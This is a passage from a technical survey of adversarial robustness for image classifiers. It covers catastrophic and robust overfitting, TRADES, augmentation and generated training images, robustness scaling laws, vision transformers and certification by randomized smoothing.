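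A random start often delays the collapse without preventing it. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that it moved the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. The collapse happens earlier with larger perturbation budgets. In Lin's experiments in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a network trained with random starts at 16/255 collapsed in epoch 9.

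Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it makes the training examples more varied. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tested this with a modified form of PGD training and found no loss of robustness (50.64%, against 50.48% for the standard form). It proposes instead that a random start helps by making the change shorter, because a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance.

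The results for the step sizes in the table fit this explanation. Suppose a pixel's perturbation starts at −5 within a budget of 8 and its gradient entry is positive. A step of 8 takes it to 3, a step of 10 takes it to 5, and a step of 16 takes it to 11, which is clipped to 8. Over all starting points, the typical length of the perturbation is about 82% of FGSM's for a step of 8 and 89% for a step of 10. With a step of 16, every value ends at the edge of its range, so the perturbation is exactly as long as FGSM's, and training collapsed as it did with FGSM.

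*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that the random start matters because it helps the network recover when a collapse begins. In one experiment, the researchers used no random start but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever they detected a collapse. The network repeatedly lost and regained its robustness and ended up robust, while training with random starts alone collapsed after about 15,000 batches. The two accounts are compatible, since shorter changes could make collapses rarer and PGD batches could repair those that still occur.

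Lin's thesis focuses on what he calls abnormal adversarial examples, which an attack produces when it fails to mislead the network. Training on them distorts the decision boundary, which leads to more of them, and their number is closely tied to the start of the collapse. Lin prevents the collapse by adding a loss term that discourages them. He also argues that the collapsed network relies on a shortcut that only looks like robustness, and he disrupts this shortcut by perturbing the weights during training.

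*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes several other remedies. N-FGSM makes the changes larger and skips the projection back into the budget. GradAlign adds a loss term that keeps the gradients at the clean and altered images similar, so that a single step remains reliable. Other methods learn the starting change with a second network or reuse information from earlier epochs.

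### Attacking only some of the images

Another way to save time is to run the full PGD attack on only part of each batch and train on the rest unaltered. Asante and colleagues choose the images whose scores change most under ordinary augmentation. If $\tilde{x}$ is an augmented copy of image $x$, made by operations such as mirroring, shifting and erasing, and $f$ returns the logits, the selection score is

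$$s(x) = \frac{\| f(x) - f(\tilde{x}) \|_2}{\| x - \tilde{x} \|_2 + \eta} ,$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The 20% or 30% of images with the highest scores receive a ten-step attack. Their reasoning is that an image can have a low loss and a large margin and still lie next to a region where the network's output changes sharply.

On CIFAR-10, attacking only the chosen 20% of images in training gave 38.49% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 36.09% for attacking every image and 31.95% for attacking a random 20%. On MNIST, the method came within half a percentage point of full adversarial training.

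The CIFAR-10 result is less impressive next to earlier work. Rice, Wong and Kolter trained the same type of network with PGD, stopped at the right time, and reached about 53% accuracy under a ten-step attack. More attack steps are unlikely to explain the 17-point gap. Asante and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network also had only 83.46% clean accuracy, which suggests that all their networks trained too briefly. Their experiment may show that selection helps when training is short, but not that it can replace a full PGD run. They also did not report AutoAttack results in their main comparisons.

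The time savings also vary. On CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, selecting 20% of the images cut training time from 36.6 minutes with full PGD training to 16.0. On CIFAR-10, it cut the time only from 18.7 to 16.1 minutes. The larger saving on CIFAR-100 depends on an unusually slow baseline, since full PGD training took twice as long there while the selective method took about the same time on both datasets. Choosing the images can also take more time than it saves. A competing method that selects images by their margin took almost 100 minutes on CIFAR-10, five times as long as attacking every image.

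Asante and colleagues also prove that their score never exceeds the steepest change in the network's output near the image, as long as the augmented copy is in the same neighbourhood. But shifting a photograph by one pixel can change many values by much more than 8/255, so we can learn little from the proof about the region the attacker can reach.

### Robust overfitting

PGD training rarely collapses suddenly, but robust test accuracy can decline gradually as training continues. In ordinary training, by contrast, test error usually keeps falling or levels off even after the network has memorised the training set. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 training, in which the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, drops sharply at epochs 100 and 150. They found that robust test accuracy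 under a ten-step attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on adversarial training examples kept falling.

A trainer can recognise robust overfitting by the widening gap between these two curves. The decline takes many epochs and leaves the network partly robust, whereas catastrophic overfitting destroys robustness almost at once. The size of the loss depends on the dataset. These are Rice and colleagues' results for L-infinity attacks, where SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers:

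| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The effect was smaller under L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.9%.

Since the decline starts just after the learning rate drops, Rice and colleagues tried schedules that lower it more gradually. The curves became smoother, but robust accuracy still fell, and its peak was lower than with the sharp drop. Larger networks reached higher robust accuracy but also overfitted. Standard remedies for overfitting helped only partly. At the end of training, robust error was 53.0% with an L1 weight penalty, 55.2% with an L2 penalty, 48.8% with Cutout and 49.1% with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels.

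To choose when to stop training without looking at the test set, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, attacked them during training and kept the weights that did best on them. This gave an error of 46.9%, close to the 46.7% for the best weights chosen with the test set itself. Only extra training images clearly improved on early stopping.

Lin argues that robust overfitting, catastrophic overfitting and overfitting in ordinary training all happen because the network memorises particular training patterns too strongly. Rice and colleagues treat robust and catastrophic overfitting as separate. In practice the two need different checks, because a network that avoids catastrophic overfitting can still lose several points of robust accuracy if it trains for too long.

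### TRADES and the loss of clean accuracy

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The clean accuracy curve levels off lower than it would in ordinary training, so measuring the difference requires training an ordinary network of the same design.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two sources of error. An image counts as a robust error either because the classifier gets it wrong without any attack, or because the classifier gets it right but a permitted change crosses the boundary. They call the second part the boundary error:

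$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error} .$$

Mądry and colleagues' network has a clean error of 12.7%. Under 20 steps of PGD, its measured boundary error is 41.5% and its robust error is 54.2%. Most of the images it misclassifies under attack are therefore ones it classifies correctly when they are unperturbed.

TRADES, Zhang and colleagues' training method, has one loss term for each part. In the form that researchers use for several classes, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes it, the loss is

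$$L(x, y) + \beta \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} D\big(p(x), p(x')\big) .$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for image $x$, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the probabilities within the budget, whether or not the answer is correct. The trainer finds $x'$ by running PGD on the divergence, and chooses $\beta$ to set the balance between the two terms. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives ordinary training. If $\beta$ is very large, the loss is lowest when the network gives every image the same probabilities, because no attack can then change them.

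TRADES won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, and Zhang and colleagues reported about 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 47% for earlier defences. Much of that advantage came from stopping training early. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. They also found that early-stopped PGD training reached 57.7%, compared with 56.6% for the best published TRADES result on the same type of network under the same attack. The main benefit of TRADES may therefore be control over the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Robey found the same trade-off with his own training method, where raising a similar parameter lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy on both networks he tested.

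### Whether the loss is inherent

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that in a simple setting no classifier can be both highly accurate and highly robust. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives a numerical version of this setting. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_0$, equals the label 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other $d$ features are weak, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean $10y/\sqrt{d}$ and standard deviation 1.

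If there are 10,000 weak features, each has a mean of 0.1 in the direction of the label and is almost useless on its own. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is ten standard deviations from zero, and a classifier that uses the sign of the average is practically always right. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 shifts that mean from 0.1 to −0.1, which makes the classifier practically always wrong. A classifier that uses only the sign of $x_0$ is 90% accurate with or without the attack.

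No other way of combining the features avoids this conflict. After the attack, the weak features of an example from class $+1$ have the same distribution as those of a clean example from class $-1$. Only $x_0$ still distinguishes the two, and it matches the true class nine times out of ten. Averaged over the classes, robust accuracy can therefore be at most nine times the clean error. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 9% robust accuracy, and one with 90% robust accuracy misclassifies at least 10% of clean examples.

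Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example. They divide a line into stripes of width $\varepsilon$ that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has zero robust accuracy, because an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always predicts the same class is right half the time, with or without an attack.

Whether these examples apply to photographs depends on how a permitted change affects the correct answer. In the stripes, a change within the budget moves a point to where a different answer is correct, which the budgets for image tests are meant to prevent. Tsipras and colleagues' setting has fragile features like those Ilyas and colleagues described, but accuracy and robustness conflict there because the strong feature is wrong 10% of the time. People recognise most photographs after a change of 8/255, so the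 visible features of real images seem to contain enough information for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If so, clean accuracy falls because those features are hard to learn from limited data with a limited network, and the loss should shrink as the data and network grow.

The evidence for this is mixed. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks lost far more clean accuracy than large ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's compilation beats Mądry and colleagues' network on both clean and robust accuracy, and the gap in clean accuracy between the robust model and the best ordinary network has narrowed from about eight points to six. But ordinary networks have improved too, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many clean errors as the best of them, compared with fewer than three times as many in 2017. The models differ in design and training data, so both comparisons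 are rough.

*Implementing Responsible AI* (2023), a review of conflicts between design goals, reports that adversarial robustness may raise clean accuracy when the training set is small and tends to lower it when the set is large. Goodfellow and colleagues' gains on MNIST fit the small-set case. One explanation is that a network with few images benefits from any extra examples, while a network with many can already exploit fragile features that adversarial training removes. This pattern compares robust training with ordinary training on the same images, so it does not contradict the finding that adding images improves robust training.

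The 2020 study that describes the TRADES loss adds unlabelled images to the training data to try to reduce the drop in accuracy. An ordinary, more accurate network labels the images, and the robust network then trains to match those labels on both the clean and attacked versions.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *AdaGAT*, also use a second network but train both networks at the same time. A small guide network learns to classify clean images, and the large target network learns to match the guide's clean outputs on attacked images. They found that the target became more robust when the guide's clean accuracy was moderately low, and less robust when it was too high. They therefore added a loss term that pulls the guide's outputs towards those of the target, and report higher robust accuracy than with the earlier method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their results suggest that the target can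 fail to match a very accurate guide's outputs under attack, so giving up some clean accuracy still helps in this form of training.

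## Adding image augmentation and generated images to adversarial training

Of the remedies for robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues tested, only extra training images clearly improved on early stopping. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers first tried cutting up and blending these images, and later generated new ones. Together with larger networks, these methods have raised the best robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 57% in 2020 to about 75%.

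### Why robustness needs more data

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues that the number of training examples a robust classifier needs grows polynomially with the number of input values.

A linear classifier shows why robustness takes more training examples than clean accuracy. Suppose each input has 10,000 features and a label of +1 or −1. Every feature has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean equal to the label times either 0.1 or −0.1. The trainer doesn't know each feature's sign, so they multiply each training example by its label and use the average of the results as the weights.

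With ten training examples, each weight has a true value of 0.1 or −0.1 plus a random error of about 0.32. On clean test inputs these errors mostly cancel. The score for the correct class averages 100, with a standard deviation of 33, so the classifier is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.05 lowers the score by 0.05 times the sum of the absolute weights. The errors do not cancel in this sum and make it larger, so the attack lowers the score by about 132, and accuracy falls to about 16%. With 100 examples, the attack lowers the score by 58, the standard deviation is 14, and robust accuracy is about 99.8%.

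Adversarial training on photographs also needs extra data. Gowal and others reached 65.87% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2020 with additional unlabelled photographs, compared with 57.14% without them. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 outside photographs that a model had labelled, robust overfitting disappeared.

### Early failures with Cutout and MixUp

The obvious way to get more images is to alter the existing ones more. Researchers tried Cutout, which blanks out patches; MixUp, which blends whole images; and CutMix, which replaces a patch of one image with a patch from another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area. All three help ordinary training, but Rice and colleagues found that such methods did not improve adversarial training, and two other groups confirmed this in 2020.

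Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) got a similar result in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* with ResNet-20, a small network they trained on seven-step PGD examples. In the runs below, they altered the images before attacking them. The attack in the last column uses Carlini and Wagner's loss.

| Augmentation | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner loss, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
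| None | 74.91% | 42.13% | 40.64% |
| MixUp | 62.66% | 40.89% | 46.29% |
| Cutout | 70.10% | 36.49% | 40.84% |
| CutMix | 62.63% | 40.72% | 48.35% |

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, so the relevant figure in each row is the lower of the two. That figure is 40.64% without augmentation, 40.89% with MixUp and 40.72% with CutMix. MixUp and CutMix therefore lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and left robustness about the same, although they seem to help a good deal against the second attack. Cutout lowered both clean accuracy and robustness.

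Huang and colleagues explain this in terms of frequency. They found that adversarially trained networks rely mostly on low frequencies, the slow variation across an image. Cutout removes some of this variation, and the other two methods don't encourage networks to use it. Network size probably matters too, since a small network already has trouble fitting adversarial examples and harder images make that worse.

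### Averaging the weights over training

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, reversed the earlier finding by combining augmentation with weight averaging. The trainer keeps a second copy of the weights, $\theta'$, and after every update moves it slightly towards the current weights $\theta$:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau \theta' + (1 - \tau)\,\theta .$$

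They set $\tau$ to 0.999, so the copy mostly reflects the last thousand or so updates, about ten epochs at their batch size. They use the averaged weights only for testing.

Weight averaging had improved adversarial training in earlier work, but it did not prevent robust overfitting. Old weights lose their influence on the average, so once the network starts to get worse, the average gets worse too. Rebuffi and colleagues suspected that averaging would help most when successive versions of the network were equally good but made different mistakes, because the average then behaves somewhat like a vote among them. A vote doesn't help if every version fails on the same images, and it becomes less accurate if the later versions are worse than the earlier ones.

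Augmentation can keep later versions of the network from getting worse. Without averaging, MixUp stopped the decline in robust accuracy, but its peak was well below that of ordinary padding and cropping, which adds a border to the image and cuts out a random 32 by 32 square. Earlier researchers saw no benefit because they compared peaks. With averaging, MixUp's robust accuracy rose throughout training and overtook that of padding and cropping. Cutout reached as high a peak as padding and cropping but still overfitted, so averaging helped it less. CutMix reached the same peak without overfitting and benefited most from averaging.

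The main comparison used TRADES to train a network with 36 million weights, with a perturbation size of 8/255. Over a baseline of padding and cropping with weight averaging, CutMix improved robust accuracy by 3.06 points and MixUp by 0.91. The four methods that paste or blank out patches, including CutMix and Cutout, also raised clean accuracy by 1.54 points on average. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute MixUp's smaller gain to its causing some underfitting while preventing overfitting.

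With a larger network, CutMix reached 60.07% robust accuracy, 2.93 percentage points above the previous best result without outside data. The tests combined two Auto-PGD attacks with a third that targets the wrong classes in turn, so a weak attack is unlikely to explain the gain. The later ResNet-20 tests do not contradict this result, because Huang and colleagues used a much smaller network and do not report using weight averaging.

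### From altered images to generated ones

An altered photograph still closely resembles the original. To measure this, Rebuffi and colleagues took 10,000 images made with each of MixUp, Cutout and CutMix and found the most similar real photograph for each image. Useful new images would be as likely to resemble test images as training images. Photographs from outside the dataset came close to this, but the augmented images mostly resembled training images.

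They then tried images from three generative models trained only on CIFAR-10's training images. The best was a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image in many small steps. Its images raised robust accuracy to 63.58%, and adding CutMix raised it to 64.20%. CutMix added only 0.62 points here, compared with nearly three on its own, which suggests that the two methods solve much the same problem.

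Later groups generated more and better images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) lists the results for WideResNets, the type of network that most of this work uses. All four networks below have 267 million weights, and an epoch means 50,000 training images. Peng and others modified the WideResNet design.

| Work | Generated images | Epochs | Clean | Robust |
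|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 1 million | 800 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| Gowal and others, 2021 | 100 million | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| Wang and others, 2023 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Peng and others, 2023 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.27% | 71.07% |

Wang and others trained the same type of network for as long as Gowal and others, using half as many generated images from a better diffusion model. Robust and clean accuracy were both about four and a half points higher, so image quality seems to matter more than the number of images at this scale, though other details of the training may also have differed.

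Generated images can almost replace real ones. Wu and colleagues trained networks on different mixtures of real and generated images for 1,000 epochs and tested them with 40-step PGD. Robust accuracy was 56.85% with real images alone, 73.56% with generated images alone, and 73.77% with nine generated images for every real one. The network trained only on real images saw each one about 1,000 times, so it had many chances to memorise them.

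### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied how much robustness could improve with more images, better images and larger networks. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generators of different quality, and each network saw nearly every image only once.

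They measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower is better, and zero means that the statistics match. Their generators ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. If $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images and $q$ the FID, their fitted formula for the loss on attacked test images is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16} .$$

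The first term is the loss from having too small a network, and halving it takes about 18 times as many weights. The second is the loss from having too few images, and halving it takes about 20 times as many images. The third does not depend on the size of the network or the dataset, so scaling cannot reduce it. Worse images raise the third term and shrink the second, so there is less to gain from adding more of them.

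Bartoldson and colleagues convert the loss to accuracy with a straight line, $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$. For a network with 267 million weights, 100 million images and an FID of 1.65, the calculation gives:

| Term | Loss |
|---|---|
| Network size | 0.064 |
| Number of images | 0.109 |
| Floor | 0.561 |
| Total | 0.733 |

The total corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 70.8%, close to the 70.69% that Wang and others reached with a network of this size and the same number of training steps. Doubling the number of weights would add about 0.7 points, and doubling the number of images about 1.2. With unlimited weights and unlimited images of this quality, only the floor would remain, and accuracy would be limited to about 84%. Perfect images would lower the floor to 0.48 and raise the limit to about 90%.

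The formula accurately predicted the loss on two sets of images that Bartoldson and colleagues had not used to fit it. But it fits poorly when they include the worst generator, and it leaves out small networks trained on very large datasets, which did worse than it predicts. The limit is also a long extrapolation. A second formula, in which poor images cause overfitting sooner, gave a minimum loss of 0.52 for perfect images, or about 87% by the same conversion.

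### Training at the best size for the budget

Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that an update with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The ratio is nine rather than eleven because an attack step needs the gradient only for the image, not for the weights. An ordinary update takes about as much computation as three forward passes. An update with TRADES takes 27, with 21 to build the attacked image and six to compute the loss and its gradient.

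Training takes about $7822 \times N \times D$ arithmetic operations in total, so for a fixed computing budget, a larger network must train on fewer images. As the budget grows, staying at the formula's minimum means increasing weights and images at about the same rate, because the exponents 0.24 and 0.23 are nearly equal. By this standard, Wang and others had trained too large a network on too few images. With the same budget, a network with 79 million weights, less than a third as many as theirs, reached 71.59%, about one percentage point higher.

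Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a network with 366 million weights on 500 million images, 300 million of them unique, using more than $10^{21}$ operations. The network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. They estimate that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time, and conclude that progress has to come from better algorithms and network designs.

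### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

The limit near 90% could be a flaw in the formula or a property of the test. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that can read images, classified each attacked image and rated their confidence. The people then classified the clean versions.

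The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, for instance because an attacked horse now looked like a dog. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

If people correctly classified all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. About a tenth of the attacked images would then no longer be recognisable by their original label, though this figure includes some ordinary mistakes, because the same people also misclassified some of the clean versions.

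If an attack within the budget makes a photograph of a horse look like a dog to people, the correct answer has changed, so the image is not an adversarial example in the strict sense. The benchmark still counts "dog" as an error, so a classifier that agrees with people about both pictures cannot be robust on that photograph. A score of 100% would therefore require a classifier to disagree with people on some images. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing these invalid images from the test. On the remaining 9,273, their network scored 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%. The gap between the network and people is about 17 points in either version of the test, but removing the invalid images brings the network closer to 100%.

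The study was very small. Its three participants all belonged to the research team, knew that the images had been attacked, and looked only at images that had fooled one network. Attacking a different network would produce different images. Attacks on hardened networks also fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, so the share of invalid images may grow as networks become more robust. The 90.46% may be close to the first formula's limit partly by coincidence, since the second formula's limit is about 87%. Larger studies with outside participants would be needed to tell whether the ceiling is 85%, 90% or 95%, but the examples do show that a budget of 8/255 can change the correct label of such small images.

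Training may have the same problem. In one example, the ten-step training attack changed an image of a horse so that it looked like either a horse or a dog, and the network would then have been trained to call it a horse. Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing such images from training too, but did not test whether this helps.

### Vision transformers and the highest scores

In *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026), Brau, Piras and colleagues still described the network of Bartoldson and colleagues as the state of the art on CIFAR-10. But at least two models have higher scores: the leaderboard model in Bunzel's compilation (75.28%) and a vision transformer from Wu and colleagues (74.97%). Brau, Piras and colleagues also report that generated images improve networks with provable robustness.

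A vision transformer divides an image into small patches and learns which patches to combine, whereas a WideResNet scans the image with small filters. Transformers overfit easily on small datasets, and earlier attempts to harden them on CIFAR-10 had produced worse results than WideResNets. Wu and colleagues expected generated images to solve this problem, because transformers already led the ImageNet leaderboard, where training images are plentiful. They trained a transformer using TRADES and Wang and others' 50 million generated images, and replaced the usual optimiser, which had left the transformer with only 75.06% clean accuracy.

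| Network | Weights | Epochs | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller transformer | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Smaller transformer | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Larger transformer | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Larger transformer | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The last run trained on 500 million images in total, as many as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, but with a sixth as many unique images of slightly lower quality. Its accuracy was still 1.26 points higher under attack and 2.08 points higher on clean images. The constants in the scaling law come only from WideResNets, so a different design can get more robustness from the same computation, and the predicted limit may not apply to it.

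The larger transformer also outperformed the best earlier models under other conditions. In Wu and colleagues' own AutoAttack tests, its robust accuracy was 86.06% on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 84.97%, and 44.07% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, compared with 42.67%. The gain in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was much larger, from 75.22% to 82.45%. Bunzel's compilation covers models from 2018 to 2024, so it does not include these results.

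### What each addition gains for its cost

The table compares the gain in robust accuracy from each step with the change in training computation. The first row is for the network with 36 million weights, and the others are for larger networks. The comparisons use results from several papers that also changed other details, and they leave out the computation needed to generate the images.

| Change | Gain | Training computation |
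|---|---|---|
| CutMix instead of padding and cropping, both with weight averaging | 3.06 points | About the same |
| One million generated images added to CutMix | 4.13 points | About 2 times |
| 100 million generated images instead of one million | 1.91 points | 2.5 times |
| Better diffusion model, with 50 million images | 4.58 points | About the same |
| Smaller WideResNet trained on more images | 0.90 points | About the same |
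| Larger WideResNet trained on 500 million images | 3.02 points | About 7 times |
| Smaller transformer instead of a WideResNet | 0.62 points | About 0.6 times |
| Larger transformer, 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000 | 2.80 points | 5 times |

With the same amount of compute, the gains came from CutMix with averaging, better images, and a better match between network and dataset. Scaling up takes more compute. Based on Wu and colleagues' training speeds, the larger transformer took about 8.5 hours for 2,000 epochs and 43 hours for 10,000 on the same cluster of Google's AI chips, so each point gained took about 12 extra hours. The smaller one took about 2.6 hours for 2,000 epochs and 7.9 hours for 6,000, or a little over four extra hours per point.

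The scaling law leads to a similar conclusion for WideResNets. For the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, it gives 73.6%, almost exactly the measured accuracy. Using ten times as much computation on a larger network and more images of the same quality would add about 2.4 points. Perfect images would add about 4.3 points with the network and the number of images unchanged.

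## Certifying predictions by voting over noisy copies

The robust accuracies in the last two sections come from attacks, so a stronger attack could lower any of them. A certificate is a proof that no attack can alter the classifier's prediction on an image while staying within a stated distance of that image. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate for a distance of at least $r$.

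Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions because a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a classifier that is confidently wrong about an image can be certified to stay wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network's prediction is stable is NP-complete, so the running time of every known exact method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Their alternative, randomized smoothing, builds a new classifier from the network and certifies that classifier instead.

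### The vote and its radius

Smoothing starts from any classifier $f$, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to choose when Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is present in the image:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I) .$$

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most likely class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ gives the same answer for every change with an L2 length below

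$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big) ,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the same inverse Gaussian function as in the formula that links errors in noise to distance.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the base classifier answers "dog" on at least 99% of the noisy copies of a photograph. The other classes share at most 1%, so $p_B$ is at most 0.01. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is the negative of $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$, the formula simplifies to

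$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p_A) = 0.5 \times 2.326 \approx 1.16 .$$

If the tester also knew that no other class gets more than 0.1% of the votes, the full formula would give a radius of about 1.35. At this noise level, certifying the standard L2 budget of 0.5 requires "dog" to win only a little over 84% of the votes.

### Why Gaussian noise gives a guarantee

If an attacker shifts an image by $\delta$, the cloud of noisy copies shifts by $\delta$ too. The overlap between the original and shifted clouds depends only on the length of $\delta$ relative to $\sigma$. The base classifier's answer at each point stays the same, so the vote between two classes, such as "dog" and "cat", can change only because some points have become more likely and others less.

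The proof looks for the base classifier that loses the most "dog" votes in this shift, among all those that start with a share of $p_A$. That classifier answers "dog" at the points whose probability the shift reduces most. For Gaussian noise, the change in a point's probability depends only on its position along the direction of $\delta$, so the worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. This is an application of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. After the shift, the worst classifier's share of "dog" votes is

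$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right) ,$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In the example, a change of length 1.0 leaves "dog" with at least 63% of the votes, and only at 1.16 could the share fall to one half.

The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so gradient masking cannot invalidate it. $R$ is also the largest radius that the vote shares alone can guarantee, because for any change longer than $R$, some base classifier with the same vote shares would produce a different winning class.

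### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

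If the candidate gets 99,000 of the 100,000 votes, the lower bound is about 0.989 and the radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ is 1.15.

The number of samples also limits the certified radius. If the true share is $p$, all 100,000 votes agree with probability $p^{100{,}000}$. This is 0.001 when $p$ is about 0.99993, so even a unanimous vote cannot support a higher lower bound on $p$. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed about $3.81\sigma$, or 1.91 at $\sigma = 0.5$, even for a classifier that always gives the same answer and so has an infinite true radius. A million unanimous votes would raise the limit only to about $4.35\sigma$.

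Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on a single 2018-generation graphics card. Predicting without certifying takes far fewer votes. With 100 votes, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 votes and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause more abstentions by finding a change within the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie, because the certificate rules out only a wrong class, not an abstention.

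Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being false. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses and that reducing the risk takes many more votes. The second claim seems overstated. With the same 100,000 votes, lowering the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest certifiable radius only from $3.81\sigma$ to about $3.64\sigma$, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy hardly depended on the failure probability.

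### Training on noise, or removing it

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if that classifier is accurate on noisy images. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is at an L2 distance of about 28 from the original, far from the images an ordinary network is trained on. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier on images with Gaussian noise of the same $\sigma$ used in the vote. This is ordinary noise augmentation, except that $\sigma$ is fixed. Such training alone gives only moderate protection against attacks, but voting turns the classifier's accuracy on noisy images into a guarantee.

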